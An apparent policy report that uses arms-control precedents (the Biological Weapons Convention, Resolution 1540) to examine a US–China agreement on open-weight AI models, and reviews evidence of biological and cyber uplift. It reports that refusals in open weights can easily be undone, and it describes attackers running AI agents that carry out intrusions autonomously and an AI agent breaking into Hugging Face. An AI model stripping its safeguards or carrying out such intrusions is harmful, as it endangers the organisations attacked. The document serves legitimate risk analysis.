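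On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. Fluegel doubted that AI could solve the problem of dual-use equipment and methods, but he saw the proposal as a useful political signal from a country that had resisted verification for decades. He urged diplomats to use AI for other tasks, such as searching public sources for hints of secret programmes and helping poorer countries to fill in their reports.

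The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) criticized the initiative as thin. The White House published no plan, and the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. On 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained the initiative to delegates in Geneva. He listed ways AI could help, such as flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He did not mention AI in his closing remarks on verification.

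Later events have mostly supported the sceptics. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) noted that delegations had submitted only one working paper before the August 2026 session, which came from Iran. At that session, the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. The United States may still want better compliance, but it has not published a system that others could examine.

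By the end of the August session, negotiators had at least informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). It also quotes the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, as warning that the whole process "risks imploding" if the group fails. The agreed paragraphs bind nobody until the group adopts the whole report. Importing countries still want a way to challenge refused export licences, while exporters want to make those decisions alone. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes transfer controls as deeply contested.

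The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. If it succeeds, the parties will probably get one body to follow developments in science and another to promote cooperation. The draft provides for a further working group on verification, which would only discuss possible measures, so inspectors are years away at best.

In September 2026 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism (Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*). He also repeated the accusation that some states conduct military biological work abroad, and named terrorists among the risks. The following month Russia, China and sixteen other countries asked the UN secretary-general to review his procedures for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, which date from 1990 (Sputnik's *Russia, 17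 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026)). It is unclear whether they want to modernise the procedures or restrict them. Russia and Iran have been the only delegations to raise objections in the working group's recent sessions, so Russia's general support for verification has not yet made agreement easier.

### Whether the transfer ban held

No public evidence proves that the Soviet Union gave a finished biological weapon to another state or to a terrorist group. The most serious accusation came in 1981, when the United States said the Soviet Union had supplied toxins to its allies in South-East Asia, where refugees had described a poisonous "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists found that samples of it were full of pollen and resembled wild honeybee droppings. The United States never withdrew the charge, but most independent scientists who studied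 the samples came to doubt it.

Even without a treaty, Moscow would have had reasons not to share. A recipient could have exposed the secret programme, and other countries' germs might one day have threatened Soviet cities. It is therefore hard to give Article III much of the credit. The clearest leaks came from open societies, whose companies and culture collections supplied Iraq before governments had proper control lists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments also worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their knowledge, so they paid many of them to do civilian research. In 1998 The New York Times reported that Iran had recruited at least a few of the scientists.

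Germ weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. Lewis puts more weight on the weapons' drawbacks. He thinks they are easy to make but unpredictable, and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. His short list of past uses omits the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, and Soviet generals plainly disagreed with him. Still, most governments probably gave up little that they wanted. The treaty may have contributed most by making germ weapons disreputable, so that governments that wanted them had to hide them and could not easily sell them.

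That would help explain why the possession ban failed and the transfer ban mostly held. The Soviet leadership broke the ban on possession when new science made germs look more valuable. Transferring them would have benefited it much less and carried a greater risk of getting caught.

### Agreement without inspectors

A treaty without inspectors works best where each party would keep its promise anyway. The United States decided to destroy its biological weapons stocks before it knew whether the Soviet Union would sign any agreement. The treaty then made that decision harder for later presidents to reverse and gave other countries a rule to write into their criminal law, neither of which required detecting a Soviet breach.

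But the treaty could not reassure either side. From at least 1980, the United States suspected the Soviet Union of violating the treaty but could not prove it, and Soviet scientists had suspicions about the United States that no visit to an American laboratory could dispel. If the United States had valued germ weapons more highly, its suspicions might have been reason enough to restart its programme. In 2001 it was still unwilling to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories and factories, even though a Soviet violation had been the clearest argument for inspections.

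A US–China agreement on open-weight releases could avoid part of this problem. It would limit what firms publish but let both countries keep their models, so neither would have to hide a forbidden stockpile. Each government would see if a firm published a model in breach of the agreement, but it might not notice a private transfer. The Soviet Union concealed a programme with tens of thousands of employees for well over a decade, and a transfer would probably be easier to hide, since one engineer can copy a model's weights onto a disk. Without some access to the other side's firms, neither government could be sure that a company had not given a withheld model to an ally or a favoured customer, who might then let it leak.

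## Resolution 1540: every state must bind its own citizens

The Biological Weapons Convention required governments to ban germ weapons on their own territory, but nobody checked whether they did. For decades this seemed to matter little, because governments mostly worried about other governments. By 2004 they also had to worry about a private network that sold the means to make a nuclear bomb, and terrorists who wanted one.

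### A. Q. Khan's customers

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch firm that served Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. From the late 1980s he and a circle of middlemen, several of them former suppliers to that plant, sold the same technology to Iran, then to North Korea and Libya. Libya's order, the most ambitious, included parts for up to 10,000 centrifuges, and the network also gave it plans for a nuclear warhead.

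The network worked through countries with weak export controls. A trading company in Dubai handled orders, and a factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge parts. The factory's owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and did not pass a general export control law until 2010.

In October 2003 the United States and its allies diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, on its way to Libya and found parts from the Malaysian factory on board. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December and handed over evidence about its suppliers. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. (Khan later withdrew the confession.)

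President George W. Bush had asked the Security Council for a resolution on 23 September 2003, a few weeks before the seizure, so the network's exposure did not prompt the request. But American and British intelligence had been following Khan for some time, and Bush used the case to call for quick action in a speech on 11 February 2004.

Terrorism was the other reason. On 22 April 2004 the Council held an open debate on the draft, recorded in the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). The British delegate, Adam Thomson, recalled that Osama bin Laden had called it a "duty" to obtain nuclear weapons and that al-Qaeda had trained recruits to use poisons. He also cited the sarin attack on the Tokyo metro and the anthrax letters of 2001. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, thought terrorists could feasibly acquire chemical or biological weapons but were much less likely to get nuclear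 ones, though no one in the debate argued against trying to stop them.

### What China took out

The Security Council's five permanent members settled most of the text before the other ten saw it. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Chatham House legal briefing (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004), reports that the United States and Britain discussed early versions between themselves and then brought in France, Russia and China. Russia also had an informal draft. Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* reports that the United States took nearly three months to write its proposal, three more to win over the other permanent members, and a final month to persuade the rest of the Council.

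China was the hardest to persuade. The drafts of December 2003 called on states "to cooperate to prevent, and if necessary interdict, shipments" that would contribute to proliferation. Interdicting a shipment means stopping it on the way, if necessary by boarding a ship. The United States had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003 to do this with partner countries, and a Council resolution might have given their boardings a firmer legal basis.

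Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN* says Beijing doubted that intercepting ships was legal. On the high seas, a warship normally needs the consent of the country whose flag a merchant ship flies to board it. China also had a grievance from 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none.

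The January and February drafts included the word "interdict". It had been removed by 24 March, when the United States formally presented the text to the whole Council, and China was the last permanent member to agree (Datan, *Security Council Resolution 1540*, 2005). The draft instead called on states to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". When a reporter asked the American ambassador, John Negroponte, whether he had given up the reference to interdiction to get China's agreement, he replied, "Well, look – any other questions?" (Acronym Institute, *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council*, 2004).

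China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, was more open about it, saying in the debate on 22 April that the sponsors had deleted the reference at his delegation's request.

But the new wording settled less than he might have hoped. The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April by fifteen votes to none, and the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) records the speeches that followed. The American delegate, James Cunningham, cited the resolution's call for cooperative action and invited all states to join the Proliferation Security Initiative. Wang said that states must pursue nonproliferation by peaceful means and in strict compliance with international law, and he insisted on developing countries' right to share dual-use technology for peaceful purposes. Each government could read the text in its own way, which probably made agreement easier.

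Other members won changes too. Germany and many countries outside the Council wanted a reference to disarmament, and the sponsors put one in the preamble. The first drafts did not provide for a committee to follow up the resolution, and the United States accepted the final arrangement only about two weeks before the vote. The committee's term grew from six months to two years.

Pakistan had the most to fear from the resolution. The sponsors added the word "henceforth" so that the resolution would not apply to past events, which protected Pakistan from new demands over Khan. They also made clear that the resolution would not oblige any state to join a treaty. Akram still warned that Pakistan would accept no inspections of its nuclear sites. The Americans wanted to finish in April because Pakistan would take over the Council's presidency in May.

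The permanent members could agree partly because they gave up little. All five already had export control laws, and Thomson pointed out that states with strong laws might not need new ones. Countries such as Malaysia had to do most of the work. An agreement on open weights would require much more of the two governments proposing it, because they would have to restrict their own leading firms.

### Three binding paragraphs

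The main duties are in the first three operative paragraphs, meaning the numbered ones that follow the preamble.

| Paragraph | What each state must do | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give no support of any kind to non-state actors that try to acquire, make, move or use the weapons | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery |
| 2 | Pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, to attempt them, or to assist or finance them | The same |
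| 3 | Keep effective controls at home: account for sensitive items, guard them, police the borders and license exports | The same, and "related materials" |

The draft of 24 March only requested compliance with paragraph 1, using the phrase "calls upon" to ask states to refrain from support. The final version, in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004), made this a legal duty by using "decides" that they shall.

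A footnote defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that this includes ordinary companies. A haulage firm that carries chemical weapons without government permission is a non-state actor, even if it has no political aims.

Datan finds it unclear whether the definition of a non-state actor would have covered Khan's network, because the network was so closely tied to the Pakistani state. If Khan acted for himself, Pakistan would have had to punish him under paragraph 2. If officials secretly approved the sales, they could have called him their agent, although approval that broke Pakistan's own laws would hardly have counted as lawful authority. His middlemen and the Malaysian factory fit the definition more easily.

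The same footnote defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery. They must also be covered by the relevant treaties and arrangements or appear on national control lists (UN Security Council, *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, 2004). The negotiators added "equipment and technology" between 16 and 19 December 2003, which greatly widened the paragraph. The definition covers dual-use goods such as the inverters and fermenters on the suppliers' lists.

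The resolution contains no list of controlled items. During the debate, Peru and South Africa complained that governments would interpret the duty differently without one, and South Africa worried about the effect on hospitals, laboratories, universities and veterinary clinics. It also observed that no buyer would admit to being a terrorist. Officials would therefore have to identify front companies, which depends less on lists than on intelligence from other governments.

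### Reports and missing laws

All fifteen Council members sit on the 1540 Committee, which decides by consensus. It asks each state to report on its laws, and a small group of experts compares the reports with a standard table of possible measures. The committee cannot punish anyone. By the spring of 2005 it had received 112 national reports, and more than 180 states have now sent at least one. If a state lacks lawyers, customs equipment or secure storage, the committee tries to find another government or an international organisation willing to help.

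The 1540 Committee (2025) lists comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022. According to BWC ISU (2022), the biological convention's support unit, a background paper for the 2022 review reported that states worldwide had on record 61 percent of possible measures for nuclear weapons, 58 percent for chemical weapons and 50 percent for biological weapons. These figures count laws and other official measures, so a country with a good statute but no customs officers to apply it can still score well. Coverage is weakest for biological weapons, which have no inspectorate and which Akram thought terrorists and others were most likely to acquire.

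On 30 November 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council extended the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reports that the members reached consensus on the extension. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still presents the resolution favourably and cites the longer mandate.

The committee has found it harder to agree on its daily business. It held seven formal meetings in 2024, but by August 2025 it was still trying to adopt a programme of work for the period to January 2026 (1540 Committee 2025). According to the United Nations, its chairman, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, told the Council that month that states had made considerable progress but that full implementation would take a long time. By November 2025, more than twenty years after the resolution passed, 156 states had named an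 official for the committee to contact and 37 had not.

### Legislation by fifteen states

Akram's main objection in April 2004 was that the Council had no right to prescribe laws for UN members. States normally accept new legal duties by signing treaties, which their parliaments can reject. He added that the Council was especially ill-suited to this subject because its five veto holders all had nuclear weapons, and nobody could use the Council to make them disarm. India, which was not then a Council member, worried that the Council was taking on wider powers to legislate for everyone, and its ambassador asked who would "monitor the monitors".

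Before 2001 the Council usually imposed duties in response to a particular crisis, such as an invasion. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst count Resolution 1540 as only the second time the Council had made general rules of this kind. The first was Resolution 1373, on terrorism, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The sponsors replied that the danger was urgent and treaties were slow. UN negotiators had been working on a convention against nuclear terrorism for about six years and finished it only in April 2005, while Resolution 1540 took seven months from Bush's speech to the vote. The sponsors also pointed out that each state could choose its own laws and penalties, and France said the Council set the goals and left the means to governments. Even so, Spain, a co-sponsor, acknowledged that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community".

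In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), the lawyer Stefan Talmon argued that the UN Charter lets the Council make general rules when international peace requires them, provided the rules are necessary and proportionate. On this view the Council can address a single urgent problem but has no general power to legislate for the world. These limits are sensible, but no court routinely reviews the Council's decisions, so in practice its members judge whether they have kept to them.

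The critics failed to block the resolution but did influence it. Pakistan voted in favour after winning its changes, and the sponsors repeatedly assured other countries that the resolution did not authorise force. An American official nonetheless told Arms Control Today the day after the vote that it was the toughest mandate the UN could give. The critics' argument also helps to explain why implementation has been uneven, since many governments had to pass laws against a danger they considered remote, under a text they had no part in writing.

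### The US–Russian initiative of 2006

The United States and Russia also tried a voluntary approach, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which Bush and Vladimir Putin announced at the G8 summit in St Petersburg on 15 July 2006. Thirteen countries, including China, attended the first meeting in Rabat that October and agreed on a statement of principles. Members promised to improve their ability to guard nuclear material, detect smuggling and respond to an attack, but the promises were not legally binding.

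The initiative concentrated on practical work, such as exercises in tracing seized uranium to its source or coordinating police and health services after an attack with a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The United States and Russia co-chaired it, and it grew to 89 countries. It survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, partly because other members, such as the Netherlands and Finland, helped run its activities.

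After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States stopped cooperating with its co-chair, and the initiative's official meetings and working groups ceased. There has been no public sign since then that they have resumed. The danger of nuclear terrorism remained, and neither government had renounced the principles, but the initiative depended on both governments convening it together, and the United States was no longer willing to do so.

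Resolution 1540 held up better than the 2006 initiative because its duties continue if the permanent members stop talking to one another. Malaysia must license its exports even in a year when the committee cannot adopt a programme of work. But the resolution gives governments fewer reasons to send experts to one another's laboratories. For AI, a US–China programme of joint testing would probably be as fragile as the 2006 initiative, whereas rules in each country's own law would be easier to keep through a crisis.

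### Whether the text already reaches model weights

Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, does not mention open-weight models. But its definition of "related materials" refers to national control lists, which governments can expand. Suppose a country lists the weights of any model that scores above a certain level on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. Whether the resolution then applies to those weights depends on several parts of the definition.

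For the resolution to cover model weights, they would have to count as technology. The argument that they do is that they hold anything the model has learned about pathogens. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the weights of some closed models in the technology section of its control list, though it announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The argument against is that the suppliers' groups usually define technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use a particular item, and a general-purpose model is not a set of instructions for one item. It also resembles software, which the groups list separately and the resolution's definition does not mention.

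The model must also be something that "could be used" for the weapons. This condition is easy to meet, since the item need not be designed for a weapon and nobody has to intend to make one. Under the same footnote, a missile counts as a means of delivery only if it is "specially designed" to carry one of the weapons. A model that gives real help with growing a pathogen would meet the condition for related materials. A weak model or a textbook might meet it too, but governments would have little reason to list either.

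It is less clear whose list counts. The text refers to "national control lists" without saying that a state is bound only by its own. If any country's list were enough, Washington or Beijing could oblige all 193 members to control model weights by changing its own regulations. Pakistan rejected a similar idea in 2004, when Akram said that nobody could impose the suppliers' groups' lists on outsiders. India also refused to accept rules written elsewhere. Letting one state legislate for the others would go well beyond the power that many states already thought excessive.

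On the more modest reading, each state must control what it has chosen to list. The resolution only encourages states to draw up lists, so a holdout supplier could avoid the duty by leaving weights off its list. A country that did list them would still owe the whole UN membership a duty to secure them against theft and enforce its export rules, and it would have to expect questions from the committee.

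A court would look beyond the resolution's text. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice said that interpreting a Council resolution may require looking at members' statements, related resolutions and later practice. The 2004 statements give some support to both readings. The sponsors repeatedly described a specific gap concerning terrorists and weapons, which favours a narrow reading, but South Africa's worry about universities and clinics suggests that delegates also understood how far the definition of related materials might reach. Later practice slightly favours the wider reading. In Resolution 2325 of 2016, the Council encouraged states to control intangible transfers of technology, such as files sent by email, and information that could be used for these weapons. But it did not require these controls, and neither the Council nor its committee has ever said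 that the definition includes model weights.

Under what seems the best reading of Resolution 1540, a country that lists model weights because of biological, chemical or nuclear risks can reasonably claim to be carrying out the resolution, but not that other countries must do the same.

Even then, the resolution would not settle whether a firm may publish model weights. Paragraph 3 requires controls that are "appropriate" and "effective", and each state decides what those words mean. A government might license every transfer of a listed model, or it might exempt published weights as public information. The duties to account for and guard items suit weights that a company keeps on its own machines, but they make little sense for a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

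Paragraphs 1 and 2 could apply without any list. A government that gave a model to a terrorist group to help it build a biological weapon would violate paragraph 1. A company that knowingly did so should be guilty of assisting the group under the laws that paragraph 2 requires. But a developer who publishes a model for everyone normally has no particular group in mind, and most criminal laws on assistance require at least some knowledge of the crime. The developer might be liable if its own tests had shown that the model could guide a novice through making a weapon, but general awareness that some stranger might misuse it would rarely be enough.

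Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but not cyber weapons such as software that shuts down a power grid or a hospital. Radiological weapons are a borderline case because the text does not name them, although Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst use dirty bombs as an example of what it covers. The resolution would not apply if a group used a model to carry out, through computer networks, the attacks on infrastructure that China's Commerce Ministry fears. The Council would need a new text to cover such attacks, which is one reason some researchers have proposed a similar resolution for AI.

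## How much open weights would help a terrorist

Nobody has publicly documented a terrorist attack in which a downloaded model played an important part, so the evidence on uplift is indirect. It comes from a laboratory experiment with novices, from tests of what models can do, and from reports on hackers, most of whom work for governments or for money.

### Novices in the laboratory

The most direct evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had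 used a model.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

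The models helped a little more on single tasks. In the group that had them, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 percent in the other group, though chance could explain a difference of that size. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The team later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

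The chat records suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often got the DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, the people using models came to find them less helpful, while those without them grew more confident that a model would have helped.

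The experiment was too small to answer its main question. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent in the two groups, but far fewer people in each group succeeded. Even if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

The experiment probably understates the danger in some ways. Participants worked alone and had only four hours of training in how to use a model, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a picture for advice. A determined group might do better, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. In other ways the experiment overstates the danger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and set the tasks separately, so nobody had to organise a whole project. They switched off the developers'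 safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, so the conditions were closer to those of someone running a downloaded model.

### Test scores and precautions

Models do much better on written tests than these novices did at the bench. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that models first matched the institute's human experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and now beat them by up to 60 percent. It also says that models are increasingly able to give live help in a laboratory. The models in the Cambridge experiment already scored well on such written tests. A government that set its threshold by written answers alone might therefore restrict models that would give a beginner little practical help.

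Developers have mostly dealt with this uncertainty by taking precautions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-5 in August, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm. Participants in the Cambridge experiment used Claude Opus 4 and, in the last two weeks, GPT-5.

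Most of these precautions lapse once the weights are public, so a developer that plans to publish them has to judge beforehand how dangerous the model could become in someone else's hands. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability. The missile annex similarly defines range as the maximum distance a missile can travel.

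### How far open models trail

If a closed model did give real help, open-weight models would probably offer similar help some months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates this delay for cyberattacks by comparing two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. When the models attacked simulated company networks from start to finish without human help, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

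AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of those tests and the simulated networks had no defenders. It also warns that the estimate does not show whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The estimate covers only cyber skills, so open models could trail by a different amount in biology.

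DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this barely slowed AISI's testers, and AISI notes that anyone who has the weights can often undo trained refusals easily. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Other measurements also show open models lagging at cyber tasks, though by different amounts. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, and its safeguards did not block such tasks. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, put open models' cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, when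 GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model.

Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability is shorter. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests, a gap Epoch compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. However, *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's figure, the gap would be seven or eight months.

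Even with an eight-month lag, open-weight models about as capable overall as those in the Cambridge experiment would have been available since the spring of 2026. The modest help that Hong and colleagues measured is therefore probably already available, and withholding future weights would not take it back. An agreement could affect only any additional help that stronger models give.

### Attackers who used DeepSeek

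The evidence of actual misuse is much stronger for hacking. In late October 2026 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported on a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies. It used ARTEX, a program that lets a language model plan and carry out an intrusion, and ran it mostly on a DeepSeek model. A person chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese.

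CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of the organisations and estimated that they had got into about 140 (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026). Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, said a person typing by hand can enter up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

Vapor Panda is an experienced espionage group, so its success is weak evidence of what a terrorist could do. A campaign against South Korean financial institutions, which exposed personal information on about 67,000 people, is a closer comparison. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike thought the campaign was probably the work of one person in China, with no confirmed link to the state. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes an FBI alert of 13 November that ARTEX lets people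 "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. Extortion gangs use it too. But a Google analyst told iTnews that there is no evidence yet of hacking without a person in charge. Stealing customer records is also much easier than shutting down a power grid.

It is harder to show that these attackers needed open weights. They could have downloaded DeepSeek's model or paid for the company's hosted service, and Help Net Security's account is consistent with either. The FBI said DeepSeek's models were popular with ARTEX users because they were capable and cheap and lacked noticeable safeguards. A hosted model can also meet that description. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon found one group that stole the credentials customers use to reach AI services and used them to pay for further thefts.

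NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes the same preference. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, said that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. They favoured DeepSeek for its weak safeguards and low cost, but some also misused ChatGPT and Claude. TeamT5 had not recorded any incidents involving the stronger Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Hardware costs therefore still keep some users from running the largest models, although this protection weakens as smaller models improve.

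The case that openness mattered is stronger for North Korea. Genians, a South Korean security firm, found several indications that the hacking group Kimsuky had used and experimented with local models, which run on the user's own machines, where no company can monitor them. The evidence does not show how much the models helped.

The spread of ARTEX shows how little withdrawing released code achieves. Its developer took the original code offline on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

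### The dispute over added risk

Critics of restrictions argue that models give attackers little extra help. In the Cambridge experiment, where everyone could use the internet, models gave no clear advantage on the main measure. Attackers already have ordinary hacking software, and the misuse of ChatGPT and Claude shows that withholding a model's weights does not keep every attacker from using it. A US–China agreement would accomplish little if the same people moved to another service.

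Supporters of restrictions reply that a small increase in a small risk can still matter when the harm is very large. Suppose a group has one chance in 1,000 of making and releasing a disease that would kill a million people. If a model multiplies that chance by 1.4, expected deaths rise by 0.0004 × 1,000,000, or 400, for every group that tries. If the starting chance is one in a million, the increase is 0.4 expected deaths. These figures are illustrative, and the Cambridge estimate concerned single tasks with materials supplied, so the real multiplier could be quite different. But people who accept the same experiment can still disagree about policy, often because they disagree about how likely an attack was to begin with.

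The need for materials and skills is a strong reason to think open weights are unlikely to enable a terrorist attack. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and in the early 1990s it tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin around Tokyo. It killed nobody with them and turned to sarin. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from an American army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years. A model cannot supply a laboratory or that kind of experience. But it can answer questions at any hour, and a good adviser might have caught some of the mistakes that led to Aum's failures. These cases therefore support the critics about groups without money or equipment, but are less reassuring about a well-funded group that mainly lacks know-how.

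The critics also point out that defenders use open models. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge doctoral student, who says that academics studying offensive techniques struggle to get special access to closed models. AISI also uses open weights in some of its safety research.

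Attackers can gain from the same access, sometimes faster than defenders. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The model could help the browser's developers too, but they still have to get an update onto every user's computer. Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders with access to the strongest closed systems have some time to look for weaknesses first. Hospitals and small banks may not have that access, or the staff to use it.

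Some of the warnings come from companies that would benefit from restrictions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, says that the leaders of closed laboratories criticise their more open competitors as inherently risky. It regards lost innovation and liberty as the greater danger. The closed laboratories do have a conflict of interest, particularly when customers can use models published by Chinese companies instead of subscribing to an American one. That is a reason to discount the laboratories' own claims, but it is a weaker objection to AISI, which has no model to sell, or to the Cambridge experiment. An association of AI developers helped to fund that experiment but had no authority over its design, and the results were hardly alarming.

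Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts in Hall's article that American restrictions would keep capable models from malicious actors, who could get them from developers elsewhere. This is a good argument against the United States acting alone, but a weaker one against a joint restriction with China, unless developers outside the agreement supplied such models instead.

On present evidence, open weights have made competent hackers faster and cheaper to equip, but closed and hosted models have had much of the same effect. In biology, the danger is plausible, but the one experiment was inconclusive and there is no public case of successful use. This evidence may justify watching the next generation of models closely and agreeing on how to test them, but it is a weak basis for withholding the kind of models that firms have been publishing.

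### Harms that cross the border

Whether both governments would lose from the same attack depends mostly on whether the damage spreads.

| Harm | Would it reach the other country? | Might the other government tolerate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contagious disease | Almost certainly, within weeks or months | Very unlikely |
| Anthrax or a toxin, which do not normally spread between people | Not directly | Possibly, if it thought itself safe |
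| Malicious software that spreads by itself | Often, by accident | Perhaps, but at some risk |
| Attack on a large bank or payment system | Partly, through markets and foreign branches | Less likely as the attack gets larger |
| Attack on a power grid or hospital | Seldom | Possibly |
| Theft of secrets | No | Yes, since both governments do it themselves |

COVID-19 is the obvious precedent for the first row. It spread around the world within months of the first known cases in Wuhan. It killed more than a million Americans. China kept severe controls for almost three years, then faced a huge wave of infections when it dropped them in December 2022. Neither government could expect to contain a deliberately released virus that spread as easily, whichever country the attacker targeted.

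Cyberattacks have also crossed borders, though less reliably. The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 disrupted British hospitals as well as Chinese universities and petrol stations, and the United States and Britain blamed it on North Korea, whose main ally is China. In November 2023 a ransomware attack on the New York broker of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China disrupted some trades in US Treasury bonds, which harmed both American and Chinese interests. But the damage was limited, and a government might accept a good deal of such damage in exchange for hurting a rival.

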